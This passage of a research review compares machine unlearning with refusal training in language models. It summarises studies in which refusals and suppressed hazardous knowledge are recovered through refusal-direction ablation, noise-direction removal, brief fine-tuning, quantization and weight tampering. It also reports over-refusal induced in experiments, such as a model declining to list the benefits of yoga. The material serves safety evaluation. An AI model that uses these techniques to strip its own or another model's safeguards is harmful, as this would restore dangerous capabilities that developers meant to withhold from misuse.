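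RMU's resistance to unrelated fine-tuning is surprising, given that ten general biology examples had closed 92% of the gap in Zephyr-7B. General biology is much closer to the hazardous material than maths is, but that might explain at most part of the difference. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* (2026), an RMU version of the same Llama model regained about nine-tenths of its lost accuracy after training on maths problems, while an IDK+AP model regained the least of the six tested. A method's robustness evidently depends on the model and training run as well as on the loss function.

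The robustness measure used by Fan, Wang and colleagues also puts refusal methods at a disadvantage. It counts lower accuracy after fine-tuning as greater robustness, whatever the accuracy was before fine-tuning. Suppose the original model scores 73%. One method lowers this to 28%, and fine-tuning brings it back to 45%. Another lowers it only to 45%, and fine-tuning brings it to 47%. The first method looks slightly more robust by final accuracy, even though fine-tuning recovered 38% of the gap it had created, compared with 7% for the second. Refusal methods tend to resemble the second case because they leave multiple-choice accuracy higher to begin with. Final accuracy is still the better guide to how much an attacker could get out of the model, but gap recovered better measures how easily fine-tuning reverses the training, as long as the gap is large enough to measure.

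### How much refusal methods differ among themselves

Fan, Wang and colleagues also reused the search for added text that Łucki and colleagues had developed. The three refusal methods gave very different results. ELM had almost no resistance, while IDK+AP lost almost none of its effect. A study that used only one of them as its baseline could therefore make the same unlearning method look either much better or clearly worse than refusal. Łucki and colleagues' DPO model, which recovered 58% of the gap on this test, can't represent refusal training in general.

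Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO also resisted added text better than RMU. Fan, Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because these methods damage the model's ability to generate text, which would also keep any knowledge it retains out of its output. Methods that resisted added text tended to resist relearning too, but the link with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning was weaker.

Quantization, another recovery test, stores each weight with fewer bits, which changes the weights without adding information. It did not restore any accuracy on WMDP. After reduction to four bits, NPO's multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 28% and RMU's went from 27% to 26%, while RMU's MMLU score fell from 60% to 56%. The refusal methods also lost accuracy on both benchmarks. Because these losses were larger on MMLU, the drops on WMDP show a generally weaker model rather than better forgetting.

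The same test had a large effect in the MUSE benchmark, where the model had learned facts from books through fine-tuning. NPO's score on questions about the forgotten books rose from 2.1 to 30.3 after quantization to four bits. Quantization can therefore recover suppressed knowledge in one setting and fail to recover it in another, so the WMDP result is weak evidence that anything was removed.

Four of the twelve methods add a step meant to make unlearning harder to reverse. One version of NPO, for example, trains the model so that small changes to the weights don't undo the forgetting. Three of the four consistently improved resistance to both kinds of fine-tuning. All four build on NPO or RMU, and none of the refusal methods had a comparable step. If a version of NPO with this step outperforms ordinary refusal training, the improvement may come from the added step, and a fair comparison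 would apply the same step to the refusal baseline.

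## Do unlearning and refusal work the same way inside the model?

Recovery tests restore much of the lost accuracy in both unlearned and refusal-trained models. One explanation is that the two kinds of training do the same thing inside the model. Researchers can check this by finding what each kind adds to the activations and removing it. If unlearning is a form of refusal, an unlearned model that can no longer refuse should also regain the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

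### The refusal direction

Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse many kinds of harmful request, from hacking to defamation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of this behaviour in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations on harmful requests and subtracted its average activations on harmless ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, the space of all the activation vectors a model could produce. They calculated a direction this way at many points in each model and kept the one that had the most control over refusal.

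Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and hardly changed their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Whether these models answer a request therefore depends largely on one direction, and removing it doesn't take away their ability to answer.

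The strength of the effect varied between models. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Qwen models complied with about 80%, while the Llama-2 models complied with fewer than a quarter when they ran with their default safety instructions.

*Minionese* (2026) reviews two studies from 2025 that complicate earlier findings. One found families of directions that can control refusal. The other found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing while its activations still mark the request as harmful.

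In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared refusals given for different reasons, such as safety, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. Each reason had its own direction. Two of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. After the researchers removed the safety direction, safety refusals almost disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

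This matters for IDK fine-tuning because "I don't know" resembles a statement of inability more than a safety refusal. A test that removes only the safety direction could leave that reply intact, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't withholding anything. Joad and colleagues suppressed refusals more broadly with a direction computed from all the refusal types together.

### Why RMU is mostly shallow

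Arditi also examined RMU with Bilal Chughtai in 2024, in an informal analysis that took a few days. They gave hazardous questions to Zephyr-7B and to the RMU version that Li and colleagues released. The two models' activations were similar in the early layers but diverged sharply at the layer where RMU's loss applies, where the RMU model's activations suddenly became much larger.

Arditi and Chughtai concluded that the RMU model adds a large, meaningless vector to its activations when the topic is hazardous, and otherwise changes them very little. This is roughly what RMU's loss trains it to do. The model must still recognise hazardous topics to add the vector selectively.

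*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates the effect of the noise with a model that should forget that an invented author's father was a florist and mother a game developer. RMU pushes the activations for both facts toward the same random vector. If they reach it, the later layers receive the same input for both parents, so the model has to respond to questions about either parent in the same way, perhaps by naming the same occupation or giving no answer.

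Arditi and Chughtai estimated the direction of the noise by comparing the two models, then removed it from the RMU model's activations. The model wrote coherent text again and regained about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity, but its answers sometimes differed from the original model's. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a certain drug, the original model named one, while the RMU model produced mostly blank lines. With the noise removed, the RMU model wrote fluently that no such mutation was known.

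They therefore divided RMU's effect into a shallow part, the noise, and a deeper part that remained after the noise was removed. They suggested that RMU had repurposed some neurons. A neuron that used to supply a fact on hazardous text might now produce noise instead, and removing the noise would not restore the fact. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

Łucki and colleagues later closed the whole biology gap in the same RMU model with a similar test. Some of the shortfall in the first analysis therefore probably arose because the noise was not fully removed, rather than because knowledge was lost.

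### Unlearning or robust refusal?

In response to the analysis, one of WMDP's authors said they were no longer sure whether RMU should count as unlearning or as "robust refusal". They pointed to a later method called "circuit breaking", which extended RMU to other kinds of harm, and thought that name might describe RMU better.

One of the two analysts said that refusal works like a classifier in front of an intact capability. It sorts requests into harmful and harmless, and a jailbreak succeeds by making it classify a harmful request as harmless. On this view, unlearning and circuit breaking interfere with the capability itself, so the model should still fail to produce a harmful answer when a jailbreak causes this error.

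This is a useful description of what unlearning aims for, but it fits RMU only in part, because the analysis found that RMU also depends on recognising the topic. Refusal training and RMU differ more clearly in what happens next. A refusing model writes a polite reply and can keep the relevant facts in its activations, while an RMU model adds so much noise to its activations that later layers can't use the facts. RMU may therefore withstand an attack that only changes how the reply begins. But if an attack stops the model from recognising the topic or removes the noise, the knowledge becomes usable again.

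### Using refusal as RMU's target

If the random vector in RMU serves only to disrupt the activations, other vectors should work too, including one that represents refusal. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested this in two ways. In the first, training moves the activations on forget-set text from their original value h₀ toward

h₀ + c·v

where v is the refusal direction and c sets how far they move. In the second, training removes the part of the activations that lies along v. Both versions keep RMU's retain loss, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with WMDP scores that cover both biology and cybersecurity:

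| Change trained into forget-set activations | WMDP | MMLU | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% | 98.1% |
| Random direction added | 34.0% | 62.7% | 4.8% | – |
| Refusal direction added | 31.8% | 62.5% | 100% | – |
| Random direction removed | 57.5% | 63.4% | – | 98.1% |
| Refusal direction removed | 38.4% | 55.1% | – | 1.9% |

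Adding the random direction lowered the WMDP score about as much as adding the refusal direction, but only the refusal direction made the model refuse every harmless request. When training removed the refusal direction, the WMDP score also fell by 20 points, even though the model refused almost nothing. A model can therefore score low on WMDP whether it refuses constantly or hardly at all. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because the MMLU score fell by nearly nine points, so general damage probably explains part of the WMDP drop.

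Training changed activations on the forget set, which covered biology and cybersecurity, but the model also refused ordinary requests unrelated to either subject. Wikipedia text may be a poor retain set for preventing this because it contains no requests. Refusal changed less in Zephyr-7B, whose refusal rate rose from 8.6% to 37.5% on harmless requests and fell from 90.3% to 49.0% on harmful ones. *ReVa*, another variant of RMU, uses a refusal vector as its target to make a model more honest about questions it can't answer.

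Two further experiments fit the account of RMU as topic detection plus a fixed disturbance. When Dang and colleagues used one random vector throughout training, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, but it fell only to 53.1% when they drew a new vector at every step. The disturbance therefore apparently has to be consistent. They also added a concept vector to the activations of models without RMU training, regardless of topic, which either left both WMDP and MMLU scores unchanged or lowered both. RMU training thus seems to limit the disturbance to the hazardous topic.

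Dang and colleagues acknowledge that both their methods may only mask the knowledge. Their experiments show that RMU-style training can produce refusal, but not that ordinary RMU does. With a random vector, refusals of harmless requests rose by only one percentage point.

### Six unlearned models, three tests

The small 2026 study in which maths problems restored most of an RMU model's accuracy also tested whether unlearning depends on refusal. It covered six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, altered with RMU, NPO, gradient difference, IDK+AP and two ILU variants, which add a step meant to make RMU or NPO withstand later fine-tuning. Before unlearning, the model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions.

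The first test removed the refusal direction. It makes sense only if a model still refuses harmful requests and the identified direction controls those refusals. Only one of the six models, ILU-RMU, met both conditions. Removing the direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its biology score did not improve. The 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 percentage points. Removing control directions made no difference to the score either.

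The other five models show how much unlearning can disturb ordinary refusal. In the RMU model, the direction controlled only part of the refusals. Both NPO models and the gradient difference model produced text too broken to test meaningfully. The IDK+AP model refused none of the harmful requests, compared with 98% for the original. This is surprising for a model trained to refuse, but the AP loss penalises refusals on retain-set text, which may have weakened refusals of everything outside the forget topic. Other experiments also suggest that side effects depend on the method. In the small models of *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026), gradient-ascent unlearning destroyed the refusals that safety training had taught, while RMU hardly affected them.

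The second test removed a direction linked to the forget topic, calculated by comparing the original and unlearned models as Arditi and Chughtai had done. The third fine-tuned each model on school maths problems. The percentages in brackets are the gap recovered:

| Method | Biology score before the tests | Topic direction removed | After maths training | MMLU before and after maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
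| RMU | 28% | 53.9% (57%) | 69.5% (92%) | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34% | 57.9% (61%) | 57.8% (61%) | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 27% | 56.4% (64%) | 49.3% (48%) | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27% | no confirmed gain | 44.3% (37%) | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26% | no confirmed gain | 54.1% (59%) | 24.9% → 54.7% |
| IDK+AP | 35% | 42.1% (19%) | 40.4% (14%) | 47.3% → 41.1% |

For ILU-RMU, removing the refusal direction closed none of the gap, while removing the topic direction closed 61% of it. Removing control directions had little effect in any model, so the gains depended on which direction the researcher removed. The gains may still be somewhat too high, because the table gives the best result for each method, and the researcher tried 16 configurations for each method that trains on answer probabilities.

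Knowledge looks harder to restore after IDK+AP than after RMU, but the difference is much smaller than the raw scores suggest. Maths training raised RMU's biology score by 41.4 points and IDK+AP's by only 5.2. However, IDK+AP had already damaged the model's general abilities. Its MMLU score was 47.3%, compared with 63.8% for the original model in Dang and colleagues' measurements. The rough correction for damage applied earlier to Łucki and colleagues' results suggests that a model this damaged could reach only about 45% in biology after the maths training, even with all its knowledge intact. Against that ceiling, IDK+AP recovered about 53% of the gap, compared with 14% without the correction, while RMU recovered all of it.

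Gradient difference has the opposite problem. The model's MMLU score was at chance before the maths training and rose by nearly 30 points, so most of its gain in biology may come from a general recovery of its abilities.

The study also checked whether the regained answers had sound reasoning behind them. After the removal of the topic direction, the researcher had the RMU and ILU-RMU models write explanations for a small sample of questions:

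| Answers checked | Sound reasoning | Text doesn't support the answer | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the regained answers came with reasoning that supported them. The rest were not necessarily lucky guesses, because the same models also reasoned badly about questions they had answered correctly all along. In the original Llama model, only about 7% of the explanations were contradictory, so unlearning evidently damaged the models' ability to explain their answers. The recovered multiple-choice accuracy therefore overstates how much useful ability returned.

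### Multiple-choice questions hardly trigger refusal

A simpler reason why removing the refusal direction might not raise a WMDP score is that the multiple-choice format may already suppress refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave WMDP questions to two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with and without the four answer options. Without the options, Llama refused in about 10% of its replies. With the options and an instruction to reply with one letter, it almost never refused, and it chose the correct letter about as often on questions it usually refused without the options as on the others.

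The difference also appears in the activations. For questions that Llama usually refused, the similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 without the answer options and 0.035 with them, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The instruction to answer with a letter was the main cause. On questions that Llama usually refused but could answer correctly, this instruction reduced the probability of a refusal-like opening from about 0.5 to 0.05. Removing the refusal direction barely changed the probability of the correct letter.

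The null result for ILU-RMU is therefore expected. The test's format already avoids most refusals, so removing refusal changes little. The result supports the conclusion that ordinary refusal doesn't cause the low score, but the test can't show whether refusal also blocks the model's written answers.

Łucki and colleagues' refusal baseline, a DPO model, probably scores near chance because it was trained against the correct option, not because it refuses. Their recovery tests may therefore have measured how easily the effect of that training can be reversed, more than how easily the model stops refusing.

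Part of the mechanism remains unclear. In Llama, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled ten components that help select an answer letter. This raised the probability of a refusal opening only from below 0.01 to about 0.05, and Qwen did not show the same effect. The behaviour is well established in these two models, but the evidence for its cause comes mostly from one of them.

### Activation fragmentation

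Recovery tests are laborious, and a failed one is hard to interpret. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measure called activation fragmentation, which they calculate from a model's activations without trying to recover anything. They start with a question about a known subject, such as Harry Potter, and make a copy in which another name replaces the subject's. If h(q) is the average activation vector for the question at one layer and h(a) the same for the anonymous copy, the difference is

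Δv = h(q) − h(a)

The subtraction cancels most of what the two wordings share and leaves what the name contributes. The differences from many questions should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

The researchers divide the questions into groups, average the differences within each group and scale each average to length 1. This gives a set of directions d₁, d₂ and so on. One of their main measures is

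F = average over all pairs of groups of ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖²

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. F is therefore 0 if all the groups point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. An average similarity of 0.8 gives an F of 0.4, and 0.1 gives 1.8.

Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors in ten chat models that had not learned the TOFU facts. Fragmentation was higher for the invented authors in all ten models, by 1.2 on average. The researchers chose the layer that separated the two groups best, which exaggerates the effect, but a fixed layer about 80% of the way through the model also separated them.

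The researchers acknowledge that there is no definitive test of what a model knows, and they use the invented authors because retraining a model without the subject is too expensive. But the two sets of questions may differ in more than whether the model knows the subject. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while TOFU's cover several unrelated people, and this alone could scatter the differences. The researchers found similar results for *Star Wars*, but that is also a single fictional world.

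They then tested whether fragmentation predicts how easily unlearned knowledge comes back. They applied five unlearning methods to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, across three subjects, and analysed about 45 of the resulting models. When they added examples to the prompt, higher F went with less recovery (rank correlation −0.51). But when they changed the activations, more scatter, by a related measure, went with more recovery (correlation +0.48). Recovery through a search for added text also correlated positively (+0.45) with a measure calculated from the raw activations.

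A rank correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank order. The change of sign is the larger problem, because a developer who sees high fragmentation can't tell whether a model is safer without knowing which recovery test an attacker will use. Peleg and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that examples in the prompt work only if the model still has a coherent direction to follow, while the other tests may have more ways to succeed when the activations are scattered.

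The measure does show differences between methods that are not visible in the models' replies. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap between Llama-3-8B's replies and the correct answers to zero but left fragmentation almost unchanged, whereas RMU changed it more noticeably. However, the study has no refusal baseline. Its DPO training used no refusals and instead taught models to prefer correct answers to retain-set questions over answers from the forget set. It is still unknown whether refusal training leaves the same pattern as gradient ascent.

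### Does shared fragility imply a shared mechanism?

Unlearning and refusal probably work differently inside the model, at least for RMU. Removing the refusal direction from an RMU-type model left its score low, while removing the topic direction from the same model restored much of its accuracy. A random vector lowers WMDP scores about as much as a refusal vector, with almost no extra refusals. Using the logit lens, Łucki and colleagues found that correct answers remain partly readable in the middle layers of a refusal-trained model but not in those of an RMU model. These results are hard to explain if RMU is just a strong form of refusal.

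Although refusal training and RMU work differently inside the model, both can lower performance in one question format and leave the facts accessible in another. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 questions in the test. But when the researchers asked about possible answers one at a time and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", these models preferred the true answer 91% of the time when it was among the candidates, compared with 96% for the original model. RMU versions of Qwen models had much more trouble ranking the true answer first as a completion, but the ones with the deepest edits preferred it every time in a yes-or-no format. All the RMU versions also damaged other abilities too much to be acceptable.

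A refusal-trained model that resists one recovery test may not resist another. Proud and Fram trained some models to keep refusing when part of the refusal direction was missing. Those models still refused 89% to nearly 100% of the target questions after the direction was removed, compared with 0% for models with ordinary refusal training. But fine-tuning broke both kinds of model within eight steps, the smallest number tested. If the two weaknesses came from exactly the same mechanism, protecting against one should have helped more with the other.

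Researchers can also train refusal and suppression separately, although the two may interact. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, applied two losses to a model that processes images and text. One teaches the model to say that information is unavailable, and the other, based on NPO, lowers the probability of the true answer. Without the NPO loss, the model still refused well but chose the correct option 50% of the time when it had to pick one. Without the refusal loss, it rarely refused properly and chose correctly 58% of the time. With both, it chose correctly 16% of the time. A model can therefore refuse well without losing the answer, but the NPO loss did little by itself, so the two parts are not fully independent.

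These results fit the simpler explanation that any brief fine-tuning is easy to reverse, whether it produces a refusal, noise or a wrong answer. There is now fairly good evidence of what the reversible change is in RMU, but the mechanism is much less clear in NPO, because removing a topic direction raised the NPO model's multiple-choice score while its written answers remained incoherent.

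## Is the knowledge still in the weights?

Fine-tuning is one of the strongest recovery tests, but when a model regains its accuracy, it may have either recovered the old knowledge or relearned it from the new data. The five examples that Łucki and colleagues used were too few to reteach the material. But training this brief may fail to recover knowledge that is harder to reach, and longer training may teach the model the answers.

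Some researchers instead count how many examples or training steps a model needs to relearn what it lost. Deeb and Roger object that this number means little by itself. Recovery after 200 steps could be fast or slow, depending on how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would need to learn it.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Their solution is to retrain a model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on the rest. They start with facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They split these facts at random into a large part, T, and a small part, V. They make the model unlearn both parts, retrain it on T, and measure its accuracy on V.

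A model can't work out when Juan Carlos became king from when Pac-Man came out. If retraining on one set of unrelated facts like these (T) restores another set (V), the facts in V must have been in the weights already. Retraining on T can uncover V because the model unlearned both sets together. If unlearning only made the model withhold a whole class of answers, training it to give the answers in T should also bring back those in V.

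Deeb and Roger used four datasets. Years contains major events of the 20th century. For MMLU, they grouped the subjects into categories with little overlap. Many WMDP questions test skills, such as working out what a piece of code returns, or depend on the same facts as other questions, so the researchers filtered the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785. The fourth dataset, Random Birthdays, pairs invented names with random birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. In each dataset, T has 628 questions and V has 157.

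They applied three methods to Llama-3-8B: gradient difference, RMU, and ordinary training on false statements made from the wrong answer options. For the main results, they chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. They used plain sentences stating the facts for unlearning, but four-option questions for retraining and testing.

They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

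recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

The original model gets the same retraining, so any benefit from practising the question format largely cancels out. However, the recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, the recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has kept only 81% of the original's accuracy above chance. In the same example, a model that guessed every answer would have a recovery rate of 36%.

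All three methods had recovery rates of at least 88% for knowledge from pretraining. Even when the researchers applied RMU to the Years dataset so forcefully that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years. The knowledge therefore survives not only because the retain loss limits unlearning.

They also checked whether the test could detect knowledge they knew was hidden in a model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the layers that had learned the facts stayed the same. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

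But if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might not uncover V, even though all the facts were still there.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

The results for Random Birthdays were very different. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% on V. If the original model scored about 98% on the birthdays, as the one in their check did, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of about 34%, close to that of the model that had never seen them.

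The researchers suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. The finding comes from a single dataset and was sensitive to a small flaw in it. In an early version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining recovered the facts after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and retraining no longer recovered the facts.

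TOFU also adds its facts to the model by fine-tuning, so gradient-based methods may really remove facts about its invented authors but still leave most pretrained knowledge of biology in the weights.

### A refusal baseline on held-apart facts

Deeb and Roger found that unlearning left most of the pretrained knowledge in place, but they did not test a refusal-trained model, so their results don't show whether unlearning removed more than refusal training would have. Any advantage must be small, though. A refusal-trained model's recovery rate could hardly exceed 100%, so a method with a recovery rate of 88% can beat it by about 12 percentage points at most.

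Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, partly fill this gap. They used DPO to train a refusal baseline that replies "I can't answer the question", and compared it with unlearned models of about three billion parameters. On TOFU, they made Llama-3.2-3B forget 40 answers, retrained it on a tenth of them and scored it on the others. In a separate test, they fine-tuned it on general instructions unrelated to the authors. The scores measure overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100, and the original model scored 90.4:

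| TOFU, overlap with the correct answers | After training | After retraining on a tenth of the answers | After unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19.5 | 48.7 | 23.4 |
| Gradient difference | 19.3 | 45.4 | 21.0 |
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 | 20.3 |
| DPO (refusal) | 19.6 | 87.4 | 26.6 |

Retraining on four answers restored nearly everything in the RMU and refusal models. The 40 questions cover only two authors, so the four answers may contain a little information about the rest. But the same retraining left the gradient ascent model below 50, so most of what returned in the other two models was probably still in their weights. RMU did no better than refusal here, while gradient ascent and gradient difference did much better, which matches the birthday results.

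Unrelated instructions restored very little in any of the models. With that test alone, all four methods would have seemed to work about equally well.

The researchers also tested knowledge from pretraining with FaithUn, a set of questions about celebrities with three answer options each. They dropped the questions that a model still answered correctly after training, so every model starts at 0%. These are the scores after retraining on a tenth of the remaining questions:

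| FaithUn, accuracy on the other questions | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 53% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 28% |
| NPO | 18% | 23% |
| RMU | 53% | 42% |
| DPO (refusal) | 32% | 48% |

Random guessing would give 33%, so only a score well above that shows recovery. By this standard, the refusal-tuned Llama showed no recovery and the refusal-tuned Qwen showed some. Whether RMU ranks above or below refusal depends on the model. The forget set has only about 33 questions, so a single answer changes a score by at least three points. NPO did best among these methods in both models, but there is still no comparison with refusal on held-out facts for hazardous knowledge in a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

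Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the recovery inside the models. For each number h in the activations, they estimated its contribution to the probability of the true answer:

A = h · ∂p(y|x)/∂h

Positive contributions support the answer and negative ones suppress it. Erasing knowledge should shrink the positive contributions, whereas hiding it should add negative ones. In most of the models, unlearning mainly added negative contributions. A small amount of retraining can then restore the answer by disrupting those negative contributions, without rebuilding the knowledge. This evidence depends on one way of estimating contributions, but it agrees with the recovery results.

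### Eight methods and their strongest recovery

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They changed the models' activations or weights in six ways and recorded the highest biology score that any of these produced:

| Method | WMDP biology before | After the strongest change | Gap recovered | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
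|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 71% | – | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 93% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 64% | 84% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 88% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 102% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 64% | 85% | 7.8 |

Several of these methods try to make unlearning harder to reverse. LAT disturbs a model's activations during training, RepNoise fills the model's representations of harmful text with noise, and TAR trains the model against simulated tampering. Only TAR withstood every change tested, but it left a model that could barely write fluently, so damage to the model may explain its resistance.

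The fine-tuning texts were biology papers, some from the forget set, so the tested facts were not held out of the fine-tuning data. But fine-tuning used at most 128 examples, and a single weight update raised the scores of six methods by more than 25 points. One update is very unlikely to have taught a model that much biology. The table slightly overstates recovery because it shows the best of many attempts.

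The results also suggest that fine-tuning is a stricter test than searching for text to add to the question. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best added text in 64 of 65 models.

Che and colleagues also tested nine chat models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that the same kinds of change defeated their refusals. However, the study scored these models on how fully they complied with harmful requests, not on WMDP. The two scores aren't comparable, so the study doesn't show whether refusal or unlearning was easier to reverse. ELM, the novice-imitation method, is the closest to a refusal baseline in the table. It recovered completely, compared with 70% for RMU.

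### A model that never learned the material

A model that never learned the material gives these scores a fixed lower end. Give the same fine-tuning to the original model, the unlearned model and the never-taught model, and call their accuracies afterwards a_O, a_U and a_N. The share of the knowledge that unlearning left in place is then roughly

S = (a_U − a_N) / (a_O − a_N)

S is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than the never-taught one, and 1 if it does as well as the original. In the birthday example, a_N is 31.2%. If a_O is 98%, a recovery rate of 35% gives an S of only about 5%. The comparison also works when fine-tuning reteaches the material, because all three models get the same fine-tuning and one that has kept the knowledge should improve faster.

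Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this control in small models of 100 million parameters. In one experiment, they pretrained one model on English and Korean text and a second on English only. They then trained the first model to match the second's next-token probabilities in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. Judging by its output, the first model appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the first learned it significantly faster than the second. Another experiment, with multiplication and division as the forgotten skills, gave the same result.

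This experiment shows that even a perfect match with the output of a model that was never taught the facts doesn't prove the facts were removed. A model could therefore get the highest possible forget quality on TOFU and still have all the facts in its weights.

Lee and colleagues then trained a third model, with random starting weights, to copy the English-only model's output. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This copying, called distillation, passed on the behaviour without the hidden ability. The result largely held for copies of unlearned models. When the original model had been unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or a method that pushes it toward uniform guesses, the copy relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than the original did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it.

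Training a copy from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version, UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old weights it replaces. Raising α removes more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the material, while using 60% to 80% as much compute. One commenter in the online discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* found the results underwhelming and guessed that more selective noise could remove the knowledge almost perfectly with about 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

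The researchers did not distil a refusal-trained model, but doing so would probably work poorly. A copy trained on ordinary documents would encounter few refusals, and it could learn the hazardous material from the true answers, which refusal training often leaves fairly probable. If so, unlearning would have a practical advantage over refusal training even when both only suppress knowledge, because a developer could distil the unlearned model to get closer to removing that knowledge.

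### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) created a model that was never taught the material behind WMDP's biology questions. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, using either the full data or data without most text on dual-use biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the biology questions. The filtered models scored at chance when they had to rate possible answers without seeing them listed as options.

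The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of biology papers from WMDP's forget set. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking. Training on Wikipedia text, which is unlikely to have taught any model the answers, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores. A model that has lost the knowledge should behave like the filtered models in this test.

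The control also showed a weakness of multiple-choice scores. Altering the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not their scores on questions without listed options. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. So some of the accuracy that returns after unlearning may come from better guessing.

Another experiment suggests that giving a model a passage containing the answer to each question can help tell ignorance from suppression. The filtered models had never learned the facts, but they answered well because they could read the passage. Filtered models with circuit breaking added often failed even with the passage. A model that can't use information it has just read about a topic is probably suppressing the topic, although it may have lost the knowledge as well.

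The filtered models are a proper control only for models with the same architecture and training data. Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, which most unlearning studies use, have no filtered counterpart. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, but RMU, NPO and refusal training on the same topic still need the same comparison.

### Methods built to resist relearning

Newer unlearning methods try to change the parts of a model that retraining doesn't easily restore. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that older methods disrupt general representations, which harmless and harmful abilities share, and that fine-tuning quickly repairs these. CIR removes the most common directions from each weight update, so that unlearning concentrates on what is specific to the target facts. They report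 more than 30 times the robustness of earlier methods on WMDP.

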